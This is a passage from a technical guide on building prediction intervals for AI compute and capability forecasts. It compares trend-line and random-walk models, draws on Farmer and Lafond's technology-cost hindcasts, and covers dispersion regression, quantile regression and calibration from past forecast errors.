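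In the trend-line column, 0.3 is the spread of the values around the trend, while in the random-walk column it is the spread of the yearly changes. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, show how the two are related. If values scatter independently around a true line, each yearly change contains the noise of two years, so its variance is twice as large. Scatter of 0.3 OOM around a line therefore produces changes with a standard deviation of 0.42 OOM. A forecaster who fitted a random walk to those data would use K = 0.42 and get half-widths of 0.85 OOM at one year and 1.97 OOM at four. The columns of the table therefore describe two different series, and fitting both models to a single series would give two different standard deviations.

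### Choosing the wrong model

The same series can't follow both models, so one of the two intervals uses the wrong formula. Clements and Hendry worked out what happens in each case.

Suppose first that the values scatter around a line by 0.3 OOM but the forecaster uses a random walk. The forecast starts from the latest value, so it includes that value's noise. For the example series, their formula gives a true standard error of 0.56 OOM at four years, compared with 0.44 for the correct line. The random-walk formula would give 1.04, making the interval nearly twice as wide as the forecast's true error requires, though at one year the width is almost exactly right.

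The opposite mistake, fitting a line to a random walk, is more dangerous because it makes the intervals too narrow. Suppose the series is a random walk with K = 0.3. Over nine years, a fitted line can follow much of the wandering, so the residuals have a standard deviation of only about 0.26 OOM. The trend-line formula would then give a standard error of 0.38 OOM at four years, while the true one is 0.81 OOM. An interval meant to contain 90% of outcomes would contain only about 60%.

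In this case, the line's central forecast is only slightly less accurate than the random walk's, which would have a standard error of 0.73. A forecaster who compared only the accuracy of the central forecasts could easily miss how badly the line's interval fails.

Clements and Hendry found the same pattern in simulations with 100 observations. The reported standard error of the growth rate was about one-twelfth of its true value when they fitted a line to a random walk, and about ten times too large when they fitted a random walk to data scattered around a line. Both discrepancies grow roughly with the square root of the sample size, so the wrong model's standard error becomes less reliable as the series gets longer.

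The correlation between consecutive changes gives some evidence about which model is right. If the data scatter around a true line, the change up to a high value tends to be large and the next change small, so the correlation is −0.5. In a pure random walk it is zero. With only eight changes, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.35, which is too large to tell the two models apart. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with most of their cost series, which they considered much too short for formal tests. They preferred the random walk partly because it forecast more accurately on average than a regression on time, especially at short horizons.

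A series of AI training runs probably contains both kinds of noise. Investment and chip supply carry over from year to year, while one unusual model or one poor compute estimate affects a single value. Suppose each value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM, and the changes in the series have a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. Half the variance of the changes then comes from errors that do not accumulate. Treating all of the variance as accumulating shocks gives a half-width of 1.39 OOM at four years, while separating the two sources gives about 1.1 OOM. If the standard errors in the data table are reliable, they make this separation possible. Without them, the random walk is the safer baseline for horizons of several years, because its main risk is an interval that is too wide.

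### Correlated yearly changes

The random-walk formula assumes that one year's shock gives no information about the next one. If a year of fast growth tends to precede another, shocks reinforce each other and the interval should widen faster. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1),

where v(t) is a new independent shock and θ is the part of last year's shock that appears again in this year's change. The correlation between consecutive changes is θ/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63, the value that best matched their forecast errors, it is 0.45.

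If K still stands for the standard deviation of a yearly change, the variance of the forecast error becomes K² × A*/(1 + θ²), with

A* = −2θ + [1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²] × (τ + τ²/m).

At θ = 0, this is the earlier formula. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) report that autocorrelation multiplies the variance by approximately (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) when the horizon and history are both long. With θ = 0.63, the variance is 1.9 times as large, so the interval is 38% wider.

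Autocorrelation makes little difference to the one-year interval. In the example series, the half-width at one year stays at 0.60 OOM with θ = 0.63, because a single change has the same spread as before. At four years, the half-width rises from 1.39 to 1.78 OOM, or from a factor of 25 to a factor of 61. With θ = 0.25, it is 1.61 OOM, or a factor of 41. These figures are approximate because the formula treats the estimated K as independent of the forecast error. Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by simulation and found excellent agreement for more than 30 changes but discrepancies for small samples.

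Negative values of θ narrow the interval. At θ = −1, each shock disappears in the following year and the model describes scatter around a straight line. The trend line and the random walk are therefore the ends of a range, and eight changes give little information about where a series falls within it. A forecaster can show intervals for several values of θ instead of estimating it from such a short series.

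### Tests on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their error formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made from past data only and compared with what followed. They collected cost series for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and K from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the series, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They chose such a short window to get many forecasts to test, and did not recommend it for real use.

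To pool forecast errors from technologies as different as milk and transistors, they divided each error by the estimated K for its series and by the factor by which the formula predicts errors grow with forecast horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should all follow a single Student distribution, regardless of technology or horizon.

The 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily, so they are far from independent. A long series also contributes many more forecasts than a short one. US milk alone, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 forecasts, about a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight didn't change the results qualitatively. To deal with the overlap, they simulated many datasets with the same series lengths, drifts and shock sizes, made the same forecasts on each, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

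Without autocorrelation, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones, and simulation-based tests strongly rejected it. With θ = 0.63, the average squared errors matched the prediction well at nearly all horizons. They were somewhat larger than predicted at one and two years, but still within the range the simulations produced. The combined errors also fell close to the Student curve. Depending on the distance measure used, between 16% and 21% of simulated datasets were further from the curve than the real data.

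This agreement is less independent than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the size of those same errors. Still, a single value had to fit 20 horizons, which was not guaranteed. But when they estimated θ separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25, and they rejected this value for the distribution of errors using simulations. The higher value may therefore be compensating for something else, such as growth rates that changed over time. They could not establish whether the model was correctly specified. Their data include several changes of trend, so the errors already reflect past breaks of that kind.

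Forecast errors fell as the window grew from four changes to 16, roughly as they should if drift and shock size are stable, so discarding old data made the forecasts worse. At the longest horizons, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant at horizons up to 11 years, and there was much less data beyond that.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules shows how wide such an interval can be even with a long history. Module prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and the fit used 33 yearly changes with θ = 0.63. Their central forecast was a further fall of about 80% between 2013 and 2030, but they gave a roughly 5% chance that the 2030 price would be at least as high as in 2013.

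### What carries over to AI

The hindcasts support the general form of the random-walk interval, whose width depends on the forecast horizon and the length of the history. They give much weaker support for any particular width in a forecast of AI compute.

Selection is one reason that the errors Farmer and Lafond measured may be smaller than those a real forecaster would have made. They used each technology's full history, including the years they then forecast, to decide which technologies were improving, and they left out 13 others, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would continue over the whole period. Similarly, people forecast AI compute because it has already grown for many years.

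Their series also measure a different quantity, the unit cost of a product, while training compute is an amount that developers decide to buy. In that respect it is closer to production than to unit cost. Farmer and Lafond briefly discuss production in an appendix and say it seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth.

AI compute has also grown faster than any technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample improved. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by 0.36 OOM a year, compared with growth of 0.65 OOM a year in the example series. Technologies that improved faster tended to have larger shocks. K was 0.36 OOM for DNA sequencing and 0.10 OOM for transistors, whose cost fell by 0.22 OOM a year. Extended to growth of 0.65 OOM a year, Farmer and Lafond's linear fit of this relationship gives K = 0.50 OOM and their fit on logarithmic axes gives 0.29 OOM,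 but neither fit has any data near that rate. The example's value of 0.3 OOM is close to the second result. Using K = 0.50 OOM instead would raise the four-year half-width from 1.39 to 2.3 OOM.

The autocorrelation may not transfer to AI either. Many of the yearly figures behind the 0.63 estimate are annual averages, and averaging a random walk makes consecutive changes look positively correlated even if the underlying shocks are independent. A yearly maximum comes from one training run, so it lacks this source of correlation. Errors in compute estimates and scatter between models also make the correlation more negative. The value of 0.63 is therefore useful for testing how sensitive an interval is to autocorrelation, but there is little reason to adopt it as an estimate for AI.

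### Predicting from experience instead of time

Predicting progress from one of its causes, rather than from time alone, might narrow the interval. An experience curve predicts costs from cumulative production, assuming that unit cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of hindcasts for 51 of the 53 technologies from the earlier tests. They assumed that future production was known, which gave the experience curve information that the time trend did not have.

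The experience curve was only slightly better than the time trend. Production usually grew exponentially, and cumulative production grew even more smoothly, so cumulative production contained almost the same information as the date. For solar modules, the two methods predicted nearly identical rates of decline, and the standard deviation of the yearly noise, in natural logarithms, was 0.145 for the experience curve and 0.153 for the time trend. The researchers warn that their series come from published examples of experience curves and probably have a strong sample bias.

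Under their formula, adding experience to the random walk with drift leaves the forecast variance unchanged if experience grows at a constant rate. If its past growth fluctuated a lot, the forecaster can estimate its effect more precisely, which reduces the error in the slope but not the error from accumulated shocks.

If training compute has grown steadily, a regression of AI capability on compute will predict capability about as well as a regression on release date, and its interval will apply only to the assumed path of compute. The compute regression is more useful for comparing scenarios in which compute grows faster or slower, provided that compute causes the gains. Lafond and colleagues make the same point about production, and caution that the causal link from experience to cost is not well established.

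## Regression in which the spread depends on covariates

In both the trend line and the random walk, the noise is the same size every year, which may be wrong for AI. As more developers with very different budgets release models, their training compute could become more scattered, and an interval based on the average past scatter would then be too narrow. A dispersion regression estimates how the spread changes with covariates, just as an ordinary regression estimates how the centre changes.

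Social scientists have used such models to study inequality. *Variance Function Regressions for Studying Inequality* (Western and Bloome, 2009) lets covariates affect both average earnings and the variance around that average, because a large residual variance may indicate risk or insecurity. There seems to be no published regression of this kind for AI trend data, so the AI calculations below are illustrations.

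### The model and its likelihood

For each observation i, the model is

y_i ~ N(μ_i, σ_i²), with μ_i = β0 + β1x_i and log σ_i = γ0 + γ1z_i.

Here y could be log10 training compute, with x a covariate for the centre and z a covariate for the spread. The same variable, such as release date, can serve as both. Modelling the natural logarithm of σ keeps σ positive for any γ0 and γ1. If z is in years, the spread changes by a factor of e^γ1 each year, so γ1 = 0.1 means growth of about 10.5% a year. If γ1 is zero, the model is an ordinary regression.

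Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. The logarithm of that probability density is

ℓ = −(n/2) log 2π − Σ [log σ_i + r_i²/(2σ_i²)], where r_i = y_i − μ_i.

A larger σ_i reduces the penalty for a large residual, but it also increases log σ_i, which lowers the likelihood. At the maximum, the ratios r_i²/σ_i² average exactly 1 and are uncorrelated with z. For example, if recent residuals are larger than the fitted σ implies, increasing γ1 raises the likelihood.

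### Fitting the model

A forecaster can fit the model in four steps:

1. Fit the centre by ordinary least squares and calculate the residuals.
2. Regress log r_i² on z_i. Halve both coefficients, since log σ is half of log σ², and add 0.635 to the halved intercept.
3. Calculate each σ_i and refit the centre by weighted least squares, with weights of 1/σ_i².
4. Starting from these values, update the γ and β coefficients in turn until ℓ stops rising.

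Stopping after the third step gives a version of Andrew Harvey's 1976 two-step method. The correction of 0.635 is needed because the logarithm of a squared standard normal variable averages −1.27, not zero. Without it, the fitted σ would be about 53% of the true σ.

The two-step method is easy to run in a spreadsheet, but a residual close to zero can distort it. If the typical residual is 0.3 OOM and one model is 0.01 OOM from the line, that model's log squared residual is 6.8 below the typical value, which gives it a large effect on the fitted spread. With normal errors, the two-step method needs about 2.5 times as many observations as maximum likelihood to estimate γ1 equally precisely.

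Stata's *hetregress* command fits both versions. According to its manual entry, maximum likelihood is more efficient if the mean and variance functions are correct and the errors are normal, while the two-step estimates are more robust if the variance function is wrong or the errors aren't normal. If the form of the variance is unknown, the manual suggests ordinary least squares with robust standard errors. Robust standard errors account for unequal variance in a confidence interval for the growth rate, but they don't estimate the scatter of a new observation, so a prediction interval still needs a model of σ.

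### Why maximum likelihood understates the spread

Least squares minimises the squared residuals, so the fitted line is closer to the data than the true line is. Maximum likelihood treats these residuals as if they were the true errors, which biases the variance estimate downward. *Information Splitting for Big Data Analytics* (2016) gives the size of this bias in an ordinary linear model as (p/n)σ², where p is the number of coefficients in the model for the centre and n is the number of observations. In the example series of nine yearly values, p is 2, so maximum likelihood understates the variance by 22% on average and σ by about 12%.

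The line also follows the values at the ends of the series more closely than those in the middle. If the true variance is constant, the expected squared residual is 62% of that variance in years 1 and 9, compared with 89% in year 5. The effect is equal at both ends, so it lowers the fitted spread without changing its trend.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for the coefficients in the centre. It subtracts a term from the log-likelihood:

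ℓ_R = ℓ − ½ log |XᵀWX|,

where X is the matrix of covariates for the centre, including a column of ones, and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights 1/σ_i². *Profile likelihoods for parameters in Gaussian geostatistical models* (2023) describes the resulting estimates as unbiased or generally less biased than those of maximum likelihood. For a constant σ, the correction amounts to dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n. *Derivative Computations and Robust Standard Errors for Linear Mixed Effects Models* (2016) compares it to the familiar division by n − 1 when calculating a simple variance.

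Even with REML, the fitted μ and σ that many programs report are not enough for a correct 90% interval, because μ ± 1.645σ ignores the uncertainty in both estimates. In the example series, with constant spread and a residual standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, maximum likelihood would give this interval a half-width of 0.44 OOM at every forecast horizon. The trend-line formula, which includes uncertainty about the line and about σ, gives 0.84 OOM at four years.

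### Adding known measurement errors

If each record has its own standard error s_i, the model becomes

y_i ~ N(μ_i, σ(z_i)² + s_i²).

The forecaster replaces σ_i² in the likelihood with σ_i² + s_i² and treats s_i as known. The regression then estimates only the scatter that isn't due to measurement error. This requires the likelihood version, since subtracting s_i² from each squared residual before taking logarithms often leaves a negative number.

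Leaving out s_i can make the scatter among models appear to change over time when it doesn't. Suppose the true scatter is 0.2 OOM in every year, while the measurement error s_i grows from 0.1 to 0.3 OOM because newer models are harder to measure. The total spread then grows from 0.22 to 0.36 OOM. A regression without s_i would treat this 61% increase as growth in the scatter among models and extrapolate it.

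When measurement error accounts for most of the scatter, the estimate of σ is sensitive to the assumed standard errors. With residuals of 0.3 OOM and standard errors of 0.27 OOM (about the standard error of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5), σ is only 0.13 OOM. If the standard errors were 0.2 OOM, σ would be 0.22 OOM. In a small sample, the fitted σ can easily be zero even if the models have scatter of their own.

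The variance to use depends on what is being forecast. An interval for a future model's true capability includes σ² but not s². An interval for the value an evaluator will publish includes both, so the forecaster has to assume a future s. The formula treats measurement errors as independent. If all models share a task suite, the likelihood also needs the covariances of their errors.

### Spread among models and forecast error

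A dispersion regression on release date estimates how widely the models of a given year are scattered, which is different from the error of a forecast made several years earlier. Letting σ change with calendar date therefore does not by itself make the interval depend on the forecast horizon. Suppose σ grows over time and the regression gives 0.4 OOM for 2030. Forecasts for 2030 made in 2026 and in 2029 would both use that value, but the 2026 forecast should have a wider interval because three more years of shocks could move the centre of the trend.

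The two quantities can move in opposite directions. If developers' methods converge, σ could fall with release date, and an interval based only on σ would be narrower for 2032 than for 2028, even though the centre for 2032 would be harder to predict.

In a simple example, each year's models scatter around a centre with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM, and that centre follows a random walk whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. A regression that gives each year its own centre would correctly estimate a constant spread of 0.2 OOM within each year. But the standard error of a forecast for a randomly chosen model would be 0.36 OOM one year ahead, 0.63 OOM four years ahead and 0.87 OOM eight years ahead, even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

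In the paper on *XGBoostLSS*, a method for predicting whole distributions, März (2019) similarly distinguishes covariates in the mean, which explain differences between group averages, from covariates in the variance, which explain how much members of the same group differ. If the groups are release years, the differences within past years are little help in predicting the average of a future year.

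A horizon-dependent interval needs both the spread around the forecast centre and the uncertainty in the centre itself, which grows with the forecast horizon. For an independent new model, the forecaster can add σ(z)² at the target date to the variance of the centre. This avoids double counting if the yearly spread includes only sampling variation within a year. With one record a year, however, the residuals may already include movements of the centre, and the data can't separate those movements from the within-year spread.

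The alternative is to fit the dispersion regression to forecast errors themselves. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) forecast French electricity consumption 24 hours ahead, then modelled the standard deviation of the forecast errors with covariates such as the time of year, temperature and cloud cover. Compared with the original intervals, this reduced the quantile loss, a penalty for inaccurate quantiles, by 14% at the 1st percentile and 11% at the 99th. A measure of accuracy averaged over the whole distribution improved by only 1.2%.

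They also had three weather forecasts and added the disagreement between the resulting consumption forecasts as a covariate for the spread. The gain over using a single weather provider without the spread regression then rose from 18% to 21% at the 1st percentile and from 11% to 17% at the 99th. Disagreement between AI forecasts might also help predict error, but estimating the relationship would require many past forecasts with known outcomes. Because the spread regression used errors at a single horizon, de Vilmarest and colleagues handled other horizons with a separate correction. Horizon can also be a covariate if the data contain errors at several horizons.

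### Choosing covariates for the spread

Release date is the most convenient covariate because the forecaster chooses the target date and so knows its future value, but it doesn't identify a cause. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) treats it as an aggregate measure of better algorithms and growing compute. In that paper, regressions on either date or compute explained over 91% of the variance in two general measures of capability. When so little scatter remains, the data contain little information about how the scatter changes.

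Training compute could be a better covariate if large runs vary less than small ones, perhaps because developers test expensive runs more carefully. But compute is hard to separate from release date. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tested how much of the main factor behind scores on many benchmarks each explained. Among the 58 models with known compute, adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variance by 16.5 percentage points. Adjusting for both date and compute reduced it by only 9.3 points, probably because later models are also larger and the two predictors split their shared variance.

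The same overlap makes the coefficients for the spread less precise. If date and log compute have a correlation of 0.9, including both multiplies the standard error of each γ coefficient by about 2.3. One is usually enough unless the forecast is for a scenario in which they diverge.

The regression can include developer type as a category, with a separate σ for each group. Costa's audit has 27 closed and 35 open-weight systems. With those numbers, a 95% interval for the ratio of the two spreads would extend by a factor of about 1.4 in each direction, so a forecaster could detect only a large difference between them. In a much larger example from Stata's manual, with the salaries of 725 university teachers, the variance among women was 0.57 times that among men, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.81.

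Disclosure and the number of benchmarks mostly affect measurement error. An inferred compute figure is less certain than a disclosed one, and a capability score from four benchmarks is usually less certain than one from twenty. If the data already include a standard error for each record, adding these covariates to σ could count the same uncertainty twice. They are more useful when standard errors are missing, and the measurement variance could then be, for example, a constant divided by the number of benchmarks. Disclosure may still affect σ if secretive developers train more unusual models, but a forecaster can't distinguish this from poor compute estimates without a sample of undisclosed runs whose compute later became known.

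Except for the date, all of these covariates need forecasts of their own. If future compute is uncertain, so are both the centre and the spread of a capability forecast. The total variance is

Var(y) = E[σ(z)²] + Var[μ(x)],

where the average and the variance are over the possible future covariates. Suppose capability rises by 10 points for each OOM of compute, the scatter around that line is 3 points and the compute forecast has a standard error of 0.5 OOM. The standard error of the capability forecast is then 5.8 points, most of it from compute. The slope is uncertain too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used capability scores, compute and release dates to estimate algorithmic progress, and its results were highly uncertain, largely because the effect of compute on capability was.

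### How precisely nine values determine a trend in spread

The likelihood shows how much each observation contributes. Its expected second derivative with respect to log σ is −2, whatever the value of σ, so an observation gives log σ a variance of ½. The fitted line for log σ therefore has the same precision as an ordinary regression line with a noise variance of ½. In large samples, the variance of the fitted log σ at z0 is

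1/(2n) + (z0 − z̄)²/(2Szz),

where z̄ and Szz are the counterparts of x̄ and Sxx in the trend-line formula, so they are again 5 and 60 in the example series.

Four years after the last value, z0 is 13. The two terms are 0.056 and 0.533, so the standard error of ln σ is √0.589 = 0.77. The 95% range for σ therefore extends a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.77) = 4.5 above and below the fitted value. If the fitted σ is 0.3 OOM, the range is 0.07 to 1.35 OOM.

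| Date in the example series | Standard error of log σ | 95% range for σ, in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the data (year 5) | 0.24 | ×1.6 |
| Last value (year 9) | 0.43 | ×2.3 |
| One year later | 0.51 | ×2.7 |
| Four years later | 0.77 | ×4.5 |
| Eight years later | 1.12 | ×9.0 |

Even if the trend line were known exactly, this range means that, given the data, the 90% half-width at four years could be anywhere from 0.11 to 2.2 OOM (a factor of 1.3 to 170).

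The standard error of γ1 is 0.091 a year. A test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting a trend in the spread only if the spread changed nearly eightfold between the first and last years. Failing to find a trend in such a short series is therefore very weak evidence that the spread is constant.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes a large sample and ignores the estimation of the centre's two coefficients. For a constant σ, the exact standard deviation of the estimated log σ with seven degrees of freedom is 0.29, compared with 0.24 from the formula. More data would narrow the range slowly. With 18 yearly values, the range for σ at four years would still be a factor of 2.3 in each direction, and with 30 it would be a factor of 1.8.

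This problem can occur even when the relationship within the data is strong. Stata's manual models the food spending of 40 households and finds clear evidence that its variance rises with income. But the variance is very uncertain at a weekly income of $100, which is near the bottom of the plotted range and far from most of the data. The estimate there is 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 21 after converting from the log scale. A forecaster who projects σ to a future date is in a similar position, with no data beyond the last observed year.

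An interval based only on the best estimate of σ leaves out uncertainty about σ. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024) describes the Bayesian solution, which averages the forecast distribution over the plausible values of the parameters. In the example, if log σ at four years has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.77, averaging over it increases the 90% half-width from 0.49 to about 0.75 OOM and the 99% half-width from 0.77 to about 2.1 OOM. Neither calculation includes uncertainty about the line.

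### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep σ constant. This introduces an error if the spread changes, but estimating a trend also introduces one. In the example series, the large-sample formula implies that a constant gives a more accurate log σ on average if the true γ1 is between −0.091 and 0.091. This range applies to every date outside the middle year, because both errors grow in proportion to the distance from it. With nine values, estimating a trend is therefore worthwhile only if the spread is likely to have more than doubled or more than halved over the period.

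| Treatment of σ | Standard error of log σ at four years | 95% range, in each direction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted trend | 0.77 | ×4.5 | Very imprecise |
| Constant | 0.24 | ×1.6 | Misses any real change |
| Trend in the data, constant afterwards | 0.43 | ×2.3 | Assumes that the change stops at the last observation |
| Prior that keeps γ1 near zero | 0.42 | ×2.3 | Understates real trends |
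| Trend shared by five independent series | 0.40 | ×2.2 | Wrong if the series have different trends |

The smaller standard errors don't include the errors in the last column, so the narrowest range isn't necessarily the most accurate one.

A forecaster can also set limits on σ. A lower limit, based on the known scatter of past models, keeps the interval from becoming too narrow, and an upper limit keeps it from becoming absurdly wide. Both limits come from judgement, and if the fitted trend in σ reaches one of them, that limit determines the forecast's spread.

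Shrinkage pulls an estimate towards a default value, and it pulls harder when the data are noisier. In the table's example, the forecaster gives γ1 a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, which means the spread probably changes by less than about 10% a year. With only nine values, the data get 23% of the weight in the estimate of γ1 and the prior gets the rest, so if the true γ1 were 0.1, the average estimate would be 0.023. The spread at four years would then appear to be 1.2 times its level in the middle of the data, when the true ratio was 2.2.

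An informative prior on the level of σ can come from other technologies, such as those that Farmer and Lafond studied. It is most useful if the forecaster chooses it before looking at the residuals. However, the interval then depends on how comparable AI is to those technologies, and nine observations can do little to correct a badly chosen prior.

Pooling combines several series, such as compute for language, image and game-playing models. Each series can have its own level of spread while all share one γ1. A less restrictive version lets γ1 differ between series but shrinks the estimates towards a common average. Shrinkage also helps when estimating spreads for individual developers. If each developer has four models, a separately estimated σ has a 95% range of about a factor of two in each direction, so developers with identical spreads would appear to differ.

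The gain from pooling depends on the series being independent. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (Huang, 2026) studies weekly disease counts in 47 Japanese prefectures, with dispersion that depends on covariates. If the prefectures are assumed independent, the sample size in the error bound is the number of prefectures times the number of weeks. Allowing any dependence between prefectures reduces this sample size to the number of weeks. In four datasets, nominal 95% intervals for national totals contained only 81% to 92% of outcomes. Huang attributes this to the model's assumption that the prefectures' counts are independent once the past is known.

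The same chip shortages, investment booms and new algorithms affect different AI series, so the series are also unlikely to be independent. Five nine-year series may contain little more information about a trend in spread than one. März cautions against modelling changes in a distribution over time without support from the data, and a single short series rarely provides that support.

### When signal and noise are hard to separate

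A curve in the trend can look like a change in the spread. If growth speeds up in the last two years of a series but the forecaster fits a straight line, some of the recent residuals will be large, and a dispersion regression may attribute them to wider spread rather than a faster trend. Conversely, a curve flexible enough to follow random fluctuations will leave small residuals and make the estimate of σ too small.

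Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, studied an extreme form of this problem. They used neural networks with far more parameters than data points to predict both the mean and the precision, 1/σ². If the mean network fits a data point exactly, the residual is zero and the precision there can grow without limit. The likelihood then grows without limit too, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution.

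The usual remedy is regularization, a penalty on complicated functions. Wong-Toi and colleagues show that penalizing only the mean or only the precision leaves the problem without a finite solution. With penalties on both, the result depends strongly on their sizes. If the penalty on the mean is too weak, the predicted mean follows nearly every data point and the predicted noise becomes tiny. If it is too strong, the predicted mean becomes almost flat and the model treats real patterns as noise. Both functions fit reasonably well in a comparatively narrow range of penalties between these extremes.

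They found sharp transitions between these outcomes in simulated data, four standard datasets and a climate dataset. Small changes in the penalties could greatly change how the model divided signal from noise. Repeated training runs with the same penalties also gave different functions, which differed most when the model overfitted. They could find good settings by searching along a single line through the grid, on which the penalties on both functions rise and fall together relative to the fit to the data. In their theory, the penalties can also be interpreted as Bayesian priors that favour smooth functions.

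Another approach is to estimate the variance only after fitting the mean. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) does this using the internal representations of a trained network. It lists overfitting of the variance as one of three problems in such networks, along with difficulties in optimization and in the representations.

The two-coefficient models above avoid the worst of this problem because a straight line can't pass through all nine yearly values. The problem can still occur in a small regression with categories. If a developer has only one AI model in the data and the regression gives that developer its own mean and σ, the residual is zero and the likelihood is infinite. Even with more data per developer, the forecaster should compare several plausible curves for the centre before interpreting a trend in σ.

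### Skew and heavy tails

The normal distribution is symmetric and makes extreme deviations very rare. Generalized additive models for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS), which the statisticians Rigby and Stasinopoulos introduced in 2005, relax both assumptions. They use a distribution with up to four parameters, and each parameter can have its own regression:

g1(μ) = η1, g2(σ) = η2, g3(ν) = η3, g4(τ) = η4.

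Here μ is the location, σ is the scale, and ν and τ usually control skew and tail weight. Each η is a sum of covariate effects, which can be straight lines or smooth curves with a penalty on roughness. The functions g keep the parameters within their permitted ranges. For example, a logarithm keeps σ positive. The dispersion regression above is the special case in which the distribution is normal and the effects are straight lines.

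Heavy tails mainly affect intervals with high nominal levels. A Student distribution with four degrees of freedom has a 90% interval about 8% narrower than that of a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, but its 99% interval is 26% wider. A forecaster who needs only a 90% interval may gain little from modelling the tails. Modelling them matters much more for questions about extreme outcomes, such as the chance that a training run is 100 times larger than expected.

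Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga (2026), in *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting*, show how much data a full GAMLSS can use. They forecast Spanish electricity prices one day ahead, with a separate model for each hour of the day, and fitted each model to 730 daily observations. They handled the many covariates with the lasso, which sets weak coefficients to zero, but fitting still failed to converge for several candidate distributions. Johnson's SU distribution, with covariates for all four parameters, gave the best forecasts of the price distribution, particularly in its tails.

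AI trend data are much scarcer. One covariate for each of the four parameters requires eight coefficients, and the example series has only nine values. Nine values also contain almost no information about the tails, since on average only 0.09 of them would fall outside a 99% interval. For a short series, a Student distribution with a fixed number of degrees of freedom is a reasonable way to allow for heavy tails, and the forecaster can test several choices of that number. Estimating a constant skew or tail parameter becomes worthwhile with perhaps a few hundred models, and letting it vary with covariates requires more.

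### Quantile regression

Quantile regression estimates the limits of an interval directly, without assuming a distribution. To estimate the 95th percentile, it finds the line q(x) that minimizes the total quantile loss. For u = y − q(x), the loss at quantile level τ is τu if u is positive and (τ − 1)u if it is negative. At τ = 0.95, a value 1 OOM above the line adds 0.95 to the loss and a value 1 OOM below it adds 0.05, so the fitted line has about 5% of the data above it. A second line fitted at τ = 0.05 gives the lower limit of a 90% interval. The interval's width can vary with x, and it doesn't have to be symmetric.

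The two lines can cross because separate fits give them different slopes. Suppose they are 0.8 OOM apart in year 5 of the example series, with the lower line rising by 0.7 OOM a year and the upper one by 0.6. The interval narrows to 0.4 OOM by year 9 and to zero by year 13, after which the lower limit is above the upper one. The forecaster can fit both lines together under a constraint that keeps them apart, or sort the predicted quantiles afterwards. Neither remedy makes the estimated width reliable beyond the range of the data. Giving both lines the same slope prevents crossing, but it also makes the width constant.

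Sample size is the more serious limit. With nine values, no data fall below a line at the 5th percentile or above one at the 95th. The resulting "90% interval" contains all nine values by construction and depends mainly on the most extreme ones. It takes about 100 observations to expect even five below the 5th percentile.

Large collections of benchmark results are better suited to the method. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly evaluated versions of language models to estimate the 98th percentile of scores on six benchmarks as an S-shaped function of log training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

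They then fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next, generally about three months later. The average error in coverage was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. On four of the six benchmarks, coverage stayed within 2 points of the nominal 98%, which still allows the share of models above the curve to be anywhere from zero to twice the intended 2%. The main exception was the hardest MATH problems, where newer models exceeded the old curve too often.

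The test provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated the curves only at levels of compute present in both periods and did not extrapolate to larger training runs. Many of the models are also variants of the same base model, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of models. Such a curve can also move quickly. In a separate regression on model size and date, the estimated 98th percentile on the hardest MATH problems for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end.

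## Setting and testing interval width with past forecast errors

A forecaster can also measure how far past forecasts missed and make the new interval wide enough to have contained most of those misses. Past misses reflect every source of error present at the time, including those that no formula includes, such as a badly chosen curve, but they don't reflect problems that have yet to occur.

### Collecting the errors

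The method uses hindcasts, in five steps:

1. Fix the forecasting rule, meaning the series, the scale, the amount of history and the formula for the central forecast.
2. Go back to the earliest date with enough history and apply the rule to the data up to that date.
3. Subtract the forecast from each later value and record the error with its forecast horizon.
4. Move forward one period and repeat until the data run out.
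5. Model the spread of the errors as a function of the forecast horizon, and use the result to set the width of today's interval.

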